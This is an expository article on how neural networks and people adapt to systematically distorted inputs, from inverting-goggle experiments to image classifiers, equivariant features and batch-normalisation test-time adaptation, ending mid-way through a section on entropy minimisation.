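# How trained models adapt to systematically distorted inputs

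## What a systematic distortion is and what adapting to it can mean

A systematic distortion changes every input a system receives according to one fixed rule. The rule may turn every picture upside down, replace each word with another, or connect a robot's sensors in a new order. Because the rule never varies, a learner can discover it and, in many cases, undo it. Researchers use such distortions to find out what a trained model has learned. For example, a model that knows ordinary English may learn to handle English in which every word has been swapped for another. It may have recovered the ordinary English, or it may have learned only which strange inputs go with which answers. Either could produce a good score on familiar tasks.

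Psychologists encountered this difficulty in people long before anyone could train a neural network. Their experiments with inverting goggles are still the easiest introduction to it, partly because the experimenters disagreed sharply about the result.

### The inverting goggles

In *Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image* (1897), the American psychologist George Stratton described eight days in which he saw only through lenses that rotated his view by 180 degrees, swapping up with down and left with right. He used one eye and had a narrow field of view, for about 87 hours in all, according to *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017), a history of the later goggle experiments at Innsbruck. At first everything looked upside down, and Hoffmann notes in *Visual adaptation* (2005) that manual work went better without looking.

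By the seventh day he could pace his room feeling "more at home in the scene than ever before". He seldom reached in the wrong direction any more, but he reached too far or not far enough, because things in what had been the upper part of his view were now closer to his hands than he expected from lifelong habit.

Whether the world looked upright again depended on what he was doing. While he moved about, and felt his body to be where the lenses showed it, everything was right side up. When he sat still, the old sense of where his unseen head and shoulders lay tended to return, and he seemed to be "viewing the scene from an inverted body". After an assistant took the lenses out, he turned the wrong way to avoid chairs, hesitated over which hand to use for a door handle, and stepped up for a staircase nearly a foot too soon. The room bewildered him for several hours. Yet it was "hardly the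 feeling, though, that things were upside down". (Sachse and colleagues have him seeing everything topsy-turvy at this point, which his own text does not support.)

Stratton explained the change as a new set of associations. Suppose a touch sensation *a* has always come with a sight at place *m* in the visual field, and a touch sensation *b* with a sight at place *n*. The lenses cross the pairs, so that *a* now comes with *n* and *b* with *m*. For some days *a* still suggests *m*, and touch and sight conflict. The conflict ends once *a* suggests *n*. On this account, neither touch nor sight has moved. He added that a whole visual field can be upright or inverted only relative to touch and movement, because turning it over leaves the relations among the things in it unchanged.

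Ivo Kohler, who worked with Theodor Erismann at the University of Innsbruck, made the bolder claim that people wearing inverting goggles eventually see the world upright. Their best-known goggles used a mirror to swap top and bottom. Sachse and colleagues describe a typical course in three phases. For the first three days, wearers saw the world upside down and held cups the wrong way up for pouring. By the fifth day, an object could suddenly look upright when the wearer traced its shape by hand. From the sixth day, Kohler reported, wearers saw upright permanently and behaved correctly. When they took the goggles off, the world looked upside down for a few minutes. Kohler once wore reversing spectacles for 124 days.

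His account of goggles that exchange left and right, which Gilinsky (1981) quotes at length in *Reorganization of Perception*, is less tidy but more informative. Walking and reaching became almost faultless after two or three weeks, while vision "still remains reversed". Vision then changed piece by piece. One wearer saw cars driving on the correct side of the road but saw mirror writing on their number plates. Cups and chess pieces, which people see in every position, gave less trouble than letters, which have one correct orientation. One man eventually read almost normally through the goggles. After he took them off, he saw *p* as *q* and read half past ten on a clock as half past one.

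These reports rest heavily on what wearers said they saw. Sachse and colleagues list later replications, including one in which Linden and colleagues (1999) tested the claim of upright vision with tasks that do not depend on the wearer's description. The participants were four men in their twenties, three of whom also wrote the paper. One wore prisms that rotated the view by 180 degrees, as Stratton's lenses had, for ten days. The others wore top-bottom mirrors of the Innsbruck type for seven, eight and ten days. All four slept blindfolded and saw only through the devices during the experiment.

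Their movements adapted quickly. By the third day they walked without a stick, and in the second half they rode bicycles and found their way through a crowded department store. Fine work stayed slow, and on the last day building a three-dimensional object from bricks still took twice as long as before.

Two tests examined how things looked to the volunteers. In the first, they judged whether strings of words formed proper phrases. Half of the strings were in normal orientation and half were upside down, which the goggles flipped back to normal on the retina. If vision had righted itself, the normal strings should have become easier to read than the upside-down ones. The volunteers did get better at reading the normal strings, but they remained slower on them than on the upside-down ones until the goggles came off. The second test used shading. People tend to assume that light comes from above,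 so a disc that is bright at the top looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a hollow. This effect depends on the disc's orientation on the retina, and knowing about the goggles should not alter it. Three of the four volunteers kept seeing the bumps and hollows that matched the inverted image. The fourth gave increasingly ambiguous answers from the fifth day.

The team also mapped the early visual areas of the brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen. They calculated the share of points on the cortex that still responded to roughly the same part of the visual field as before. This share would have been close to 0% if the map had reversed, and close to 100%, less the variation between scanning sessions, if it had not changed. It was between 64.5% and 86% in three volunteers. None of the four volunteers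 ever reported upright vision.

A study of four people over ten days cannot show what happens after 124 days, and the scans could not detect subtler changes in how individual nerve cells respond. But by Kohler's timetable, upright vision should have arrived on the sixth day, and it did not. Something further along in the brain probably does change, at least when left and right are reversed. *Sustained Functional Plasticity can be Induced in Human Parietal Cortex* reports that after seven to ten days of left-right reversal, people's behaviour had adapted and areas of the posterior parietal cortex, a region that helps to guide movement by sight, had shifted their responses from one side of the visual field to the other. In *Through the inverting glass*, Degenaar (2014), who wore left-right goggles himself, argues that the dispute relies too much on the metaphor of a "visual image" and that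 a finer analysis of how sight and movement fit together can resolve it.

There is little dispute about behaviour. Barton, Treister and colleagues (2014), in *Paradoxical visuomotor adaptation to reversed visual input is predicted by BDNF Val66Met*, find that across earlier studies people recover near-normal skill after more than seven days of continuous wear. So a person can ride a bicycle while the world still looks upside down. Adapted behaviour and changed perception therefore need separate evidence, as do changes in a model's answers and in its internal states.

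### How a neural network takes in an input

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. It takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple further step, such as setting negative results to zero. In symbols, leaving out some details,

a₍ₖ₎ = σ(W₍ₖ₎ a₍ₖ₋₁₎),

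where W₍ₖ₎ holds the weights of layer k, σ is the further step, and a₍ₖ₎ is the list of numbers that comes out. That list is the layer's activation for this input, and it feeds the next layer. In ordinary use the weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations differ for every input.

A network receives a picture as the brightness values of its pixels, which many networks group into small square patches. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network first turns each token or patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In a trained language model, tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings, so the embeddings already reflect part of the language's structure. Later layers combine the embeddings, and the language model outputs a probability for each possible next token.

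Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on new data after the main training has ended. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, based on inputs that come without correct answers. In-context learning changes no weights. The prompt contains examples of a pattern, and the model picks up the pattern through its activations alone.

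A model can adapt to a distortion through fine-tuning, which can change its first layer, or through in-context learning, which uses its existing layers unchanged.

### What a distortion preserves and what it destroys

A systematic distortion applies the same rule T to every ordinary input x, so the model receives x′ = T(x). Random noise instead changes each input in a new, unpredictable way. In an adversarial change, an attacker tailors the change to one particular input to cause a mistake.

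A distortion is invertible if a reverse rule T⁻¹ recovers every original, so that T⁻¹(T(x)) = x. Let h be the task, meaning the function that gives the right answer for each ordinary input. The right answer for a distorted input is then

h(T⁻¹(x′)) = h(x),

and a model that could compute the left-hand side would lose nothing. Invertibility guarantees only that such a solution exists. It does not make the solution easy to find: a good cipher is invertible too, and its designers work to make the inverse as hard to discover as possible.

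Other distortions destroy information. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ have different correct answers but T(x₁) = T(x₂), no model can answer both correctly from the distorted input alone. How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose a rule halves every digit and rounds down, so that 6 and 7 both become 3. A model can still tell whether the original digit was at least 6, but no amount of training will let it tell whether the digit was even or odd. Blur and added noise similarly destroy information in photographs, and distortions of this kind are usually called corruptions.

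Real distortions often combine invertible and non-invertible changes. The mirrors that three of the Frankfurt volunteers wore turned the scene upside down, which is invertible, but also cut off everything outside a strip 22 degrees high. This narrow view may have caused some of the clumsiness that remained at the end. A fair account of any model's failure also has to allow for the possibility that some of it came from lost information.

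### Three ways to adapt

We can split a trained model into an early part A and a later part B, so that its answer to an ordinary input x is B(A(x)). When a distortion T changes the inputs to T(x), training can restore good answers in at least three ways.

The model can adapt by input translation, which means undoing the distortion at the start. Its early part, A, changes to a new version A\*, with A\*(T(x)) ≈ A(x), and its later part, B, stays the same. The model should then succeed on unpractised tasks, because B can still do everything it could before. It should also have trouble when normal inputs return, because A\* will undo a distortion that is no longer there. A person who had adapted to inverting goggles in this way would see the world upside down on taking them off. The Innsbruck wearers reported this for a few minutes, but Stratton did not.

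Invariance means that the early part gives both versions of an input nearly the same internal state: A\*(T(x)) ≈ A\*(x). If those states still contain the information the later part needs, the network should again succeed on unpractised tasks, and this time it should also handle normal inputs. However, it loses information about which version it received. A network that is fully invariant to half-turns cannot distinguish an upright picture from an upside-down one, and it will confuse 6 with 9.

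In re-mapping, the model learns to link distorted inputs to the correct outputs without correcting the distortion itself. It can become very good at the tasks it practises, but this practice helps with other tasks only where they happen to resemble the practised ones. Its performance on normal inputs is harder to predict. It will make mistakes if the new links have overwritten the old ones, but not if it stores the two sets separately and can distinguish normal from distorted inputs.

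So restoring normal inputs is a good way to detect invariance but doesn't distinguish translation from re-mapping well. Errors after the distortion ends, which psychologists call after-effects, show that something in the learner has changed, but not where. In an experiment by Held and Freedman that Hoffmann describes, people reached for targets through prisms that shifted their view sideways. Those who moved their own arms showed after-effects, while those whose arms were moved by an outside force did not. We can learn a good deal from this about the feedback that adaptation needs, but not whether the world looked any different to the participants. Unpractised tasks separate translation from re-mapping much better.

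By that standard, the Frankfurt results look mostly like re-mapping. Everyday movement recovered with practice. Translation should have reversed the results of the shading test, but they stayed the same in three of the four volunteers. The reading results also fit re-mapping. After the goggles came off, the volunteers immediately read normal text at their old speed and kept their new skill at reading text that reached the eye inverted, as one would expect if the new links existed alongside the old ones.

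The three ways can occur together. Kohler's wearer who saw traffic correctly but number plates in mirror writing had adapted differently to different things in one scene. A model may likewise translate common words and only re-map rare ones. It may also learn the underlying structure afresh, in an arrangement unlike the original. It would then pass tests on new tasks even though its internal states no longer resembled the old ones. The main question is whether the model has a faithful representation, meaning internal states that preserve the relations among the undistorted things and that the model uses on tasks it has not practised.

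### A worked example with digits

Suppose someone writes every digit *d* as (*d* + 3) mod 10, which means adding 3 and keeping only the last digit. The digits 0 through 6 become 3 through 9, and 7, 8 and 9 become 0, 1 and 2. The written sum "4+5" then means 1+2, and its answer, 3, is written as 6. Likewise, "2+1" means 9+8, and its answer, 17, is written as 40. Since the answers are also in code, the function to learn is T(h(T⁻¹(x′))), which decodes the input, adds the numbers and encodes the result.

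Suppose two models practise the same 60 of the 100 sums of two single digits until they make no mistakes. One has memorised a table of 60 answers, and the other has worked out the shift and undoes it before adding. Their answers to the practised sums are identical, but only the second model can answer the remaining 40, because they are not in the first model's table.

Partial success on the held-out sums is harder to interpret. A memoriser that also treats sums as the same in either order can answer "5+4" from its entry for "4+5". If the 60 practised sums were chosen at random, this alone would give it about 22 of the other 40 on average, without its having learned any of the code.

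A cleverer shortcut is to add the written digits as they stand and subtract 3. For "4+5", this gives 9 − 3 = 6, which is correct. It works because each written digit is 3 too high, so the sum of two written digits is 6 too high, while the written answer should be only 3 too high. Applied to last digits, this rule gives the right answer for all 100 sums, including those the model has never seen, without working out which number each digit stands for. The rule fails if the model carries it over to multiplication. "4×5" means 1×2, which is 2 and is written as 5, but multiplying the written digits and subtracting 3 gives 17, with last digit 7. A model that has undone the shift gets 5 without practice, provided that it could already multiply. Testing a model on held-out cases of a practised task can therefore miss a shortcut that testing it on a new task would reveal.

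If ordinary digits return, a model that always undoes the shift will read a plain "4+5" as 1+2 and answer 6 instead of 9. Invariance would prevent this error, but it is impossible here without some sign of which code is in use. The model would need the same internal state for 0 as for 3, for 3 as for 6, and so on through all ten digits, so it could not tell any digit from another. Invariance suits distortions whose results are recognisable as distorted, such as an upside-down photograph of a street, but it fails when every distorted input is also a valid ordinary one.

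With real networks nobody can read the method off the weights as easily as in this example, so researchers combine several kinds of test:

- Accuracy on held-out cases measures how well the model answers inputs, or whole tasks, that it has not practised under the distortion.
- Comparison of activations measures how closely the internal states for T(x) match those for x, layer by layer.
- A probe, a small model that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information from activations, reveals whether that information is present, though a structure can be readable and still go unused, as happens with words given new relations within a single prompt.
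- A causal intervention changes or removes part of the internal computation, and the researchers then check whether the model's answer changes with it.

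## Image classifiers trained on distorted pictures

An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. Most of the classifiers in this section learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. By 2018 the best of them named the objects in clean photographs about as accurately as people did, but they were less accurate than people on distorted photographs. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people and networks on twelve distortions, then trained networks on distorted pictures to see how much the training helped.

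### People and networks on twelve distortions

ImageNet has 1,000 narrow categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. The researchers grouped some of them into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair and clock, so that guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. A volunteer in a dark room saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise meant to cut short further processing in the brain. The volunteer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Most experiments had five or six volunteers, and there were 82,880 trials in total. To get a network's answer, the researchers added up the probabilities it gave to the narrow categories within each everyday category and chose the everyday category with the largest total.

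One of the distortions removed colour, and another replaced each colour with its opposite at the same brightness. Others lowered the contrast, blurred the picture, kept only its fine detail, turned it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or added a random amount to every pixel (uniform noise). Any picture can be decomposed into waves of light and dark. Phase noise shifted each wave by a random amount, and power equalisation gave the waves the same strengths in every picture. The last three distortions scrambled the picture's structure in different ways.

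The distortions that rely on random values are not systematic ones. Turning a picture loses nothing, and swapping its colours loses almost nothing. Low contrast is a borderline case. The rule for contrast *c* is

new value = *c* · old value + (1 − *c*)/2,

which anyone can reverse on paper. But a picture file usually stores 256 levels of brightness, and at 5% contrast only about 13 of them remain in use, so the fine gradations have gone.

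Three well-known networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people on the colour changes. People did slightly better on low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation, and much better on the other distortions, including plain rotation. As the pictures got worse, people kept using all 16 categories about equally, while the networks increasingly chose only a few. One of the networks, ResNet-152, labelled nearly every image with strong uniform noise a bottle.

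### Practice on one distortion, on two and on eight

Geirhos's team then trained networks from scratch on the 16 categories, using about a fifth of ImageNet. All had nearly the same 50-layer design. The team trained nine networks for 100 passes through the data, each on a single kind of picture: ordinary colour, greyscale, or one of seven distortions at varying strength. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, that the team measured at one medium strength.

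| Test pictures | People | Network trained on ordinary colour pictures | Network trained on the same kind of picture as the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour | 88.5 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Greyscale | 86.6 | 87.8 | 95.6 |
| Contrast of 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 89.4 |
| Phase noise | 57.4 | 23.3 | 81.4 |
| Turned by 90 degrees | 78.5 | 36.5 | 89.0 |
| Uniform noise | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | no data | 6.1 | 79.4 |

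People scored just under 50% on both blurred pictures and pictures reduced to fine detail, while the networks trained on them scored 78% and 93% respectively. Trained networks therefore outperformed people on every distortion for which the team had human results. The comparison favoured the networks, though, because each had gone through its distorted pictures a hundred times, while the volunteers had about ten minutes of practice.

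Training on one distortion hardly helped with others. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise to people. Yet the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2% on uniform noise, and the one trained on uniform noise scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, which is chance level. Training on phase noise left a network no better at classifying rotated pictures (37.7%) than training on ordinary pictures did.

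The network trained on uniform noise also did poorly on clean pictures, scoring 8.1% on ordinary colour photographs and 9.8% on greyscale ones. About an eighth of its training pictures had contained no noise, but those were grey and had 30% contrast, and apparently the network could not handle even this difference. The failure resembles the after-effects in the goggle experiments, except that this network had not learned to classify ordinary pictures beforehand. Part of the failure may occur because such networks rescale their activations using averages stored during training. A classifier can update these averages while it is in use.

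A second group of networks trained for 200 passes on pictures, half with uniform noise and half with another distortion. They learned both distortions. The network trained on uniform and salt-and-pepper noise reached 85.4% on uniform and 89.6% on salt-and-pepper. But no network trained on uniform noise and a different distortion got above 6.3% on salt-and-pepper. Much of the improvement on the distortions used in training may also have come from the longer training, because a network trained only on uniform noise rose from 80.3% to 89.8% when the number of passes doubled.

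The last two networks were each trained on eight kinds of picture. The first scored between 71.5% and 95.9% on its eight, but 13.6% on salt-and-pepper noise, which was left out of its training. The second, trained without uniform noise, scored between 74.7% and 95.5% on its eight and 11.0% on uniform noise. One network can evidently learn to classify eight kinds of picture without learning to handle distortions in general.

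A network that removed uniform noise perfectly could still fail to remove salt-and-pepper noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels suits the first and ignoring extreme pixels suits the second. The results therefore don't show that these networks merely re-mapped distorted pictures to labels. To test whether a network has recovered the underlying structure, researchers have to keep the distortion the same and change the objects.

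The scores are now out of date, because networks trained on far larger image collections later narrowed the gap with people and closed it on many of these distortions. This improvement is less clear evidence of generalisation than it seems. Collections gathered from the web already contain many faded, blurred and sideways photographs, so the networks may have seen similar distortions during training.

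People and networks can also be equally accurate but see in quite different ways. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) recommend measuring error consistency, which is whether people and networks fail on the same pictures. If a person and a network each get 90% right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of the pictures and both be wrong on 1%, so only agreement above 82% is evidence that they see alike. Wichmann and Geirhos concluded that networks were promising but not yet adequate models of human object recognition.

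### Measuring invariance

Invariance is the simplest account of how a network could cope with both normal and distorted pictures. To check for it, researchers feed in both versions of an object, record the activations **a** and **b** at a chosen layer, and compute their cosine similarity,

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖).

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so only their direction matters. For (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0) the similarity is 1, because the second list is the first one doubled. For (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3) it is 0.

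A high value can be misleading. A network that gave every picture the same activation would score a perfect 1 and be useless. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, therefore subtract a baseline. Let I be the average similarity between an object and its transformed version, and U the average similarity between two different objects, one of them transformed. Their adjusted measure is

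(I − U) / (1 − U).

If I is 0.95 and U is 0.20, the result is about 0.94, which is strong invariance. If U is 0.90 instead, the result is only 0.5, because the network responds similarly to almost everything. A result of 0 means that an object differs from its own transformed version as much as from another object.

Researchers trained seven standard network designs on computer-drawn objects from ten classes, such as buses, bottles and tables. In each run, every object appeared under one kind of change: rotation, shifting, scaling, brightness, contrast or a new viewpoint. The test objects came from ten classes that the networks had never seen. For each test object, the researchers compared last-layer activations to pick the most similar of five candidates. This method identified the transformed version of the same object about 90% of the time, or about 70% for changes of viewpoint, compared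 with 20% for guessing. Training on five objects per class, 50 in all, was enough for this. Networks that had seen only untransformed objects did much worse, and their activations for a car turned by 90 degrees could be very similar to those for a horse turned by 5 degrees.

These results show that a network can learn an invariance from one set of objects and apply it to others. Invariance to one transformation does not transfer to others, except that brightness and contrast helped each other. This lack of transfer agrees with what Geirhos's team found for noise.

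However, it was the researchers who compared the activations, and the classifiers had no way to name the new objects. Teaching them the new names would require further training, which can erase the invariance. Biscione and Bowers avoided this by adding a network that only judged whether two pictures showed the same object. After training on rotated objects, it judged new classes correctly 96.6% of the time, while a version trained without rotation scored 50.6%, about the same as guessing. In this case at least, the network's own answers relied on the invariance that carried over to new objects.

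### Distorting only some of the categories

For a stricter test, Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, trained networks on some categories using half normal and half transformed pictures, and on the remaining categories using only normal ones. They then tested the networks on transformed pictures from both groups. A network should recognise a blurred dog after seeing only sharp dogs if it has learned a general invariance to blur, but not if it has learned blurred cats and blurred cars case by case.

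The researchers used twelve transformations and two sets of pictures: ImageNet, and a collection of more than 50,000 photographs of 388 people's faces, with each person as a category. They then increased the number of transformed categories step by step.

When very few categories were transformed during training, the networks scored close to 100% on transformed pictures from those categories and failed on transformed pictures from the others. The near-perfect score came from a shortcut. If only one person ever appears blurred during training, blur alone is enough to identify that person. The networks therefore mostly classified blurred pictures of other people as someone from the blurred group.

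As the number of transformed categories grew, accuracy on the untransformed ones rose, while accuracy on the practised ones fell somewhat because the shortcut stopped working. How quickly it rose depended on the transformation:

- Colour changes needed only a few transformed categories, since networks trained on normal pictures already coped with them fairly well.
- Blur and similar filters brought large gains, roughly in proportion to the number of transformed categories for faces. On ImageNet the gains came quickly at first and then slowed.
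- Noise did about as well as blur on ImageNet but worse on faces, where it also hurt the practised categories.
- Rotation by 90 or 180 degrees gained only a few percentage points, even at the largest number of transformed categories.

The team suggests that rotation is hard because it moves the parts of an object relative to the picture frame, and a network of this kind has trouble relating parts that are far apart. A half-turn rearranges the pixels, though only mildly, since neighbouring pixels stay together. The evidence on rotation comes from one network design and only from faces. ImageNet photographs already show objects at many angles, so the team could not keep rotation out of the normal pictures in that dataset.

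Zaidi and colleagues also looked at single neurons, the individual numbers in an activation. If a neuron's value is *f*(x) for the normal picture and *f*(T(x)) for the transformed one, its invariance is

1 − | *f*(T(x)) − *f*(x) | / ( *f*(T(x)) + *f*(x) ).

A neuron that gives 0.8 for one version and 0.4 for the other scores about 0.67. One that responds to only one version scores 0. The team counted only clearly active neurons, because neurons that never respond are trivially unchanged and would distort the average. To check this choice, they switched off the inactive neurons, which made up 80% to 90% of the total for a given picture. This lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%, while switching off the active neurons reduced accuracy to a very low level.

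For all the transformations, invariance measured in this way rose together with accuracy on the unpractised categories. It had no such connection with accuracy on the practised ones, which could be excellent with almost no invariance. The paper concludes that invariance drives the wider robustness. The data make this likely but do not prove it, because both quantities rose with the number of transformed categories and nobody removed invariance alone to test whether robustness also fell. There is firmer evidence that a network can handle distorted pictures from practised categories very well without giving the original and distorted versions similar internal states.

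The two studies seem to disagree about rotation. Biscione and Bowers got strong invariance for new classes from only ten rotated ones, while Zaidi's team got very little from a great many rotated faces. The difference in training may partly explain this. Biscione and Bowers rotated every class, so rotation didn't help predict the label and the network could ignore it. In the mixed training used by Zaidi's team, rotation helped indicate which group a face belonged to, so information about it was useful to the network. Biscione and Bowers also used single objects on a black background, which are much easier to tell apart than 388 faces, and they measured similarity between activations, which is an easier test than naming the right person.

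These measures also can't distinguish invariance from input translation when a network has to handle both normal and distorted pictures. If its first layers detect an upside-down face and turn it upright, all later activations will be nearly the same for both versions. Zaidi and colleagues found that invariance increased gradually from layer to layer, which doesn't suggest a single early step that undoes the distortion, but a gradual correction would produce the same pattern.

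### Features that change in step with the picture

A network may also cope with a distortion by registering it in an orderly way. Write *f*(x) for the activation that a picture x produces. An orderly response means that

*f*(T(x)) = R(*f*(x)),

where R is a fixed rule that acts on activations and is the same for every picture. Mathematicians call this equivariance. Invariance is the special case in which R does nothing. When R does something, the activation still records which version the network received, and anyone who knows R can predict what the activation would have been if the picture had changed. Such features keep both the object and the distortion, so an equivariant network need not confuse 6 with 9.

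Colour is a convenient place to look for such a rule. Hues lie on a circle, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, and adding a fixed angle to every hue is an invertible distortion. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, took image networks that had finished training, left their weights alone, and fed them pictures of simple shapes whose hue *h* went once round the circle. Each number in the activation then traces a repeating curve, which one can write as a sum of waves, or harmonics:

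average + *a*₁ cos *h* + *b*₁ sin *h* + *a*₂ cos 2*h* + *b*₂ sin 2*h* + …

The first harmonic goes up and down once per trip round the circle, the second twice, and so on. The first two harmonics accounted for 84% to 88% of the total variation for every shape. A complicated response to colour would have spread the variation over many harmonics. The activations also moved in nearly the same directions across shapes, but how far they moved depended on the shape.

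This makes the rule R very simple. Turning the hue by an angle Δ changes the first pair of waves as follows:

cos(*h* + Δ) = cos Δ · cos *h* − sin Δ · sin *h*
sin(*h* + Δ) = sin Δ · cos *h* + cos Δ · sin *h*

The new pair is the old pair rotated by Δ, whatever the original hue. The second pair rotates by 2Δ, but it could not identify a hue by itself because opposite hues on the circle give it the same values.

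Being able to read the hue from an activation doesn't guarantee that such a rule exists. Suppose a network kept only the three numbers cos *h*, sin *h* and cos 2*h*. The first two identify the hue completely, so a probe that looked only for hue would score perfectly. But the value of cos 2*h* after a turn depends on sin 2*h*, which is missing, so no fixed linear rule can produce all three new numbers from the old ones. With sin 2*h* added, an exact rule exists, but the probe's score would be the same.

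Sun then trained a small network to convert the activations into a six-number code. When the hue changes by Δ, two of the numbers stay fixed and the other four form two pairs, which rotate by Δ and 2Δ. The network learned the conversion, with the rotation fixed in advance. On shapes not used in this training, the code gave the hue with a median error of 3.4 degrees out of 360. The error was 8.0 degrees on regions of real photographs dominated by one hue, and 19.6 degrees on regions with more mixed colours. The code failed near grey because grey has no hue.

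Sun's control experiment suggests that the vision networks did not discover the circle of colours through training. A network with random, untrained weights scored 0.976 on a measure of how cleanly the features kept the circular pattern, while a trained one scored 0.868. The pattern is already in the pixels, and the network's design carries it into the features. Training reorganised the pattern and made it somewhat less pure. Orderly change in a model's activations is therefore weak evidence of learning until someone has run the same test on an untrained copy.

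To test causally whether the later layers can use the rule, Sun fitted one linear rule for a 90-degree hue rotation, applied it to the activations of an unchanged photograph, and compared the effect later in the network with that of a photograph whose colours had actually been rotated. A score of 1 means the two effects match, and 0 means the edit was no better than leaving the activations alone. The score fell from 0.60 at an early layer to 0.10 at a late one in ResNet-50, and from 0.71 to 0.15 in ConvNeXt-T, a newer design. Two transformer networks showed the same decline.

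The experiment also shows that a purely geometric measure can be badly misleading. At 15 of the 42 places Sun tested, a random rotation of the activations scored highest for resembling the true change, but at all 15 its downstream effect was worse than that of making no edit.

Late layers may still register colour despite the decline with depth, because a single linear rule will also fail if the right rule varies with the object or the starting hue. Sun has some evidence that it does vary. In a test on rendered shapes, a method that first read off the current hue and then applied a rule for that 40-degree stretch of the hue circle came 1.6 to 15.9 times closer to the true activations than making no change did. At all five layers compared, the best single rule for the whole circle did worse than making no change.

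## Image classifiers that adjust themselves during use

Training on distorted pictures works only if someone knows in advance which distortion to expect. When a car drives into fog or a hospital replaces a scanner, nobody supplies labelled examples of the new pictures. Test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model during use, therefore needs some other sign that something is wrong. The simplest methods use averages of the network's internal activations, and others use the network's confidence in its answers.

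### Recomputing the averages inside the network

Many image networks consist largely of small filters, each of which computes the same weighted sum of neighbouring pixels at every position in the picture. The map of values that a filter produces is a channel. Batch normalisation, a standard component of such networks, puts each channel on a common scale:

output = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β.

Here z is a value in the channel, and μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over all positions in a batch of pictures. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β. Training also stores long-run averages of μ and of the variance σ², which the network applies to every picture in ordinary use.

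The stored mean and variance no longer match the channel's values when the images change. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.75, and a filter's weights add up to 8, so the channel's mean is 6. Suppose also that its standard deviation is 2. Reducing the contrast to 50% turns each pixel value x into 0.5x + 0.25, so each channel value z becomes 0.5z + 2. The mean falls from 6 to 5, and the variance falls from 4 to 1.

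| | Low value | Middle value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel value, clean picture | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| After normalisation | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Channel value, 50% contrast | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Normalised with the stored mean 6 and deviation 2 | −1.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Normalised with the recomputed mean 5 and deviation 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

With the stored values, a strong response of 1.5 shrinks to 0.25. With values recomputed from the low-contrast pictures, the change disappears. The same happens for any change from z to az + b with a above zero, because the mean becomes aμ + b and the deviation becomes aσ:

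(az + b − aμ − b)/(aσ) = (z − μ)/σ.

This is input translation, because all later layers can work as before once the first layer's output is back to normal. The adjustment leaves no after-effect, since a batch of clean pictures restores the clean averages, but the network can no longer distinguish a faint batch from a vivid one.

The effects of fog and blur can't be described by one scale and one shift per filter, so each layer can cancel only the part of the distortion that changes the means and variances of its own activations. The next layer works on what remains. The correction is therefore spread across the whole network and remains incomplete.

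As expected, low contrast is among the easiest distortions to correct. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small network on CIFAR-10-C, a set of distorted pictures from ten categories. At the strongest distortion setting, recomputing the averages raised accuracy on low-contrast pictures from 33.9% to 86.9%.

### Results on ImageNet-C

The usual large test is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It contains 75 versions of the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures, made by applying 15 distortions at five severities each. The distortions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), low contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Most of them destroy some information. The dataset also includes four extra distortions for tuning.

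Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed the averages of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. Its accuracy over all 75 versions rose from 39.2% to 50.7% when it could use all the pictures with the same distortion, and to 48.6% when it saw eight at a time. A small batch gives unreliable averages, so they blended the new mean with the stored one:

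μ = N/(N + n) · μ(stored) + n/(N + n) · μ(new),

where n is the number of new pictures and N sets how many pictures the stored mean counts for. They blended the variances in the same way. With N = 16, a single picture moves the mean only one seventeenth of the way, yet even this improved the results.

The gain depends on the pictures sharing a distortion. When Schneider and colleagues mixed all the distortions and severities together, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because no single mean suits both fog and noise. Recomputing also did not help on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, where the error stayed above 99%. They infer that in ImageNet-C the features a network relies on are still present but wrongly scaled, while in ImageNet-A the features themselves are the problem. Networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures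 did not improve either, and the largest became slightly worse. Such broad training seems to have already removed most of the shift.

### Confidence in place of labels

Recomputing the averages leaves γ and β alone. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adjusted these as well, by making the network more confident. They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities p that it gives to the classes:

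H = −Σ p log p.

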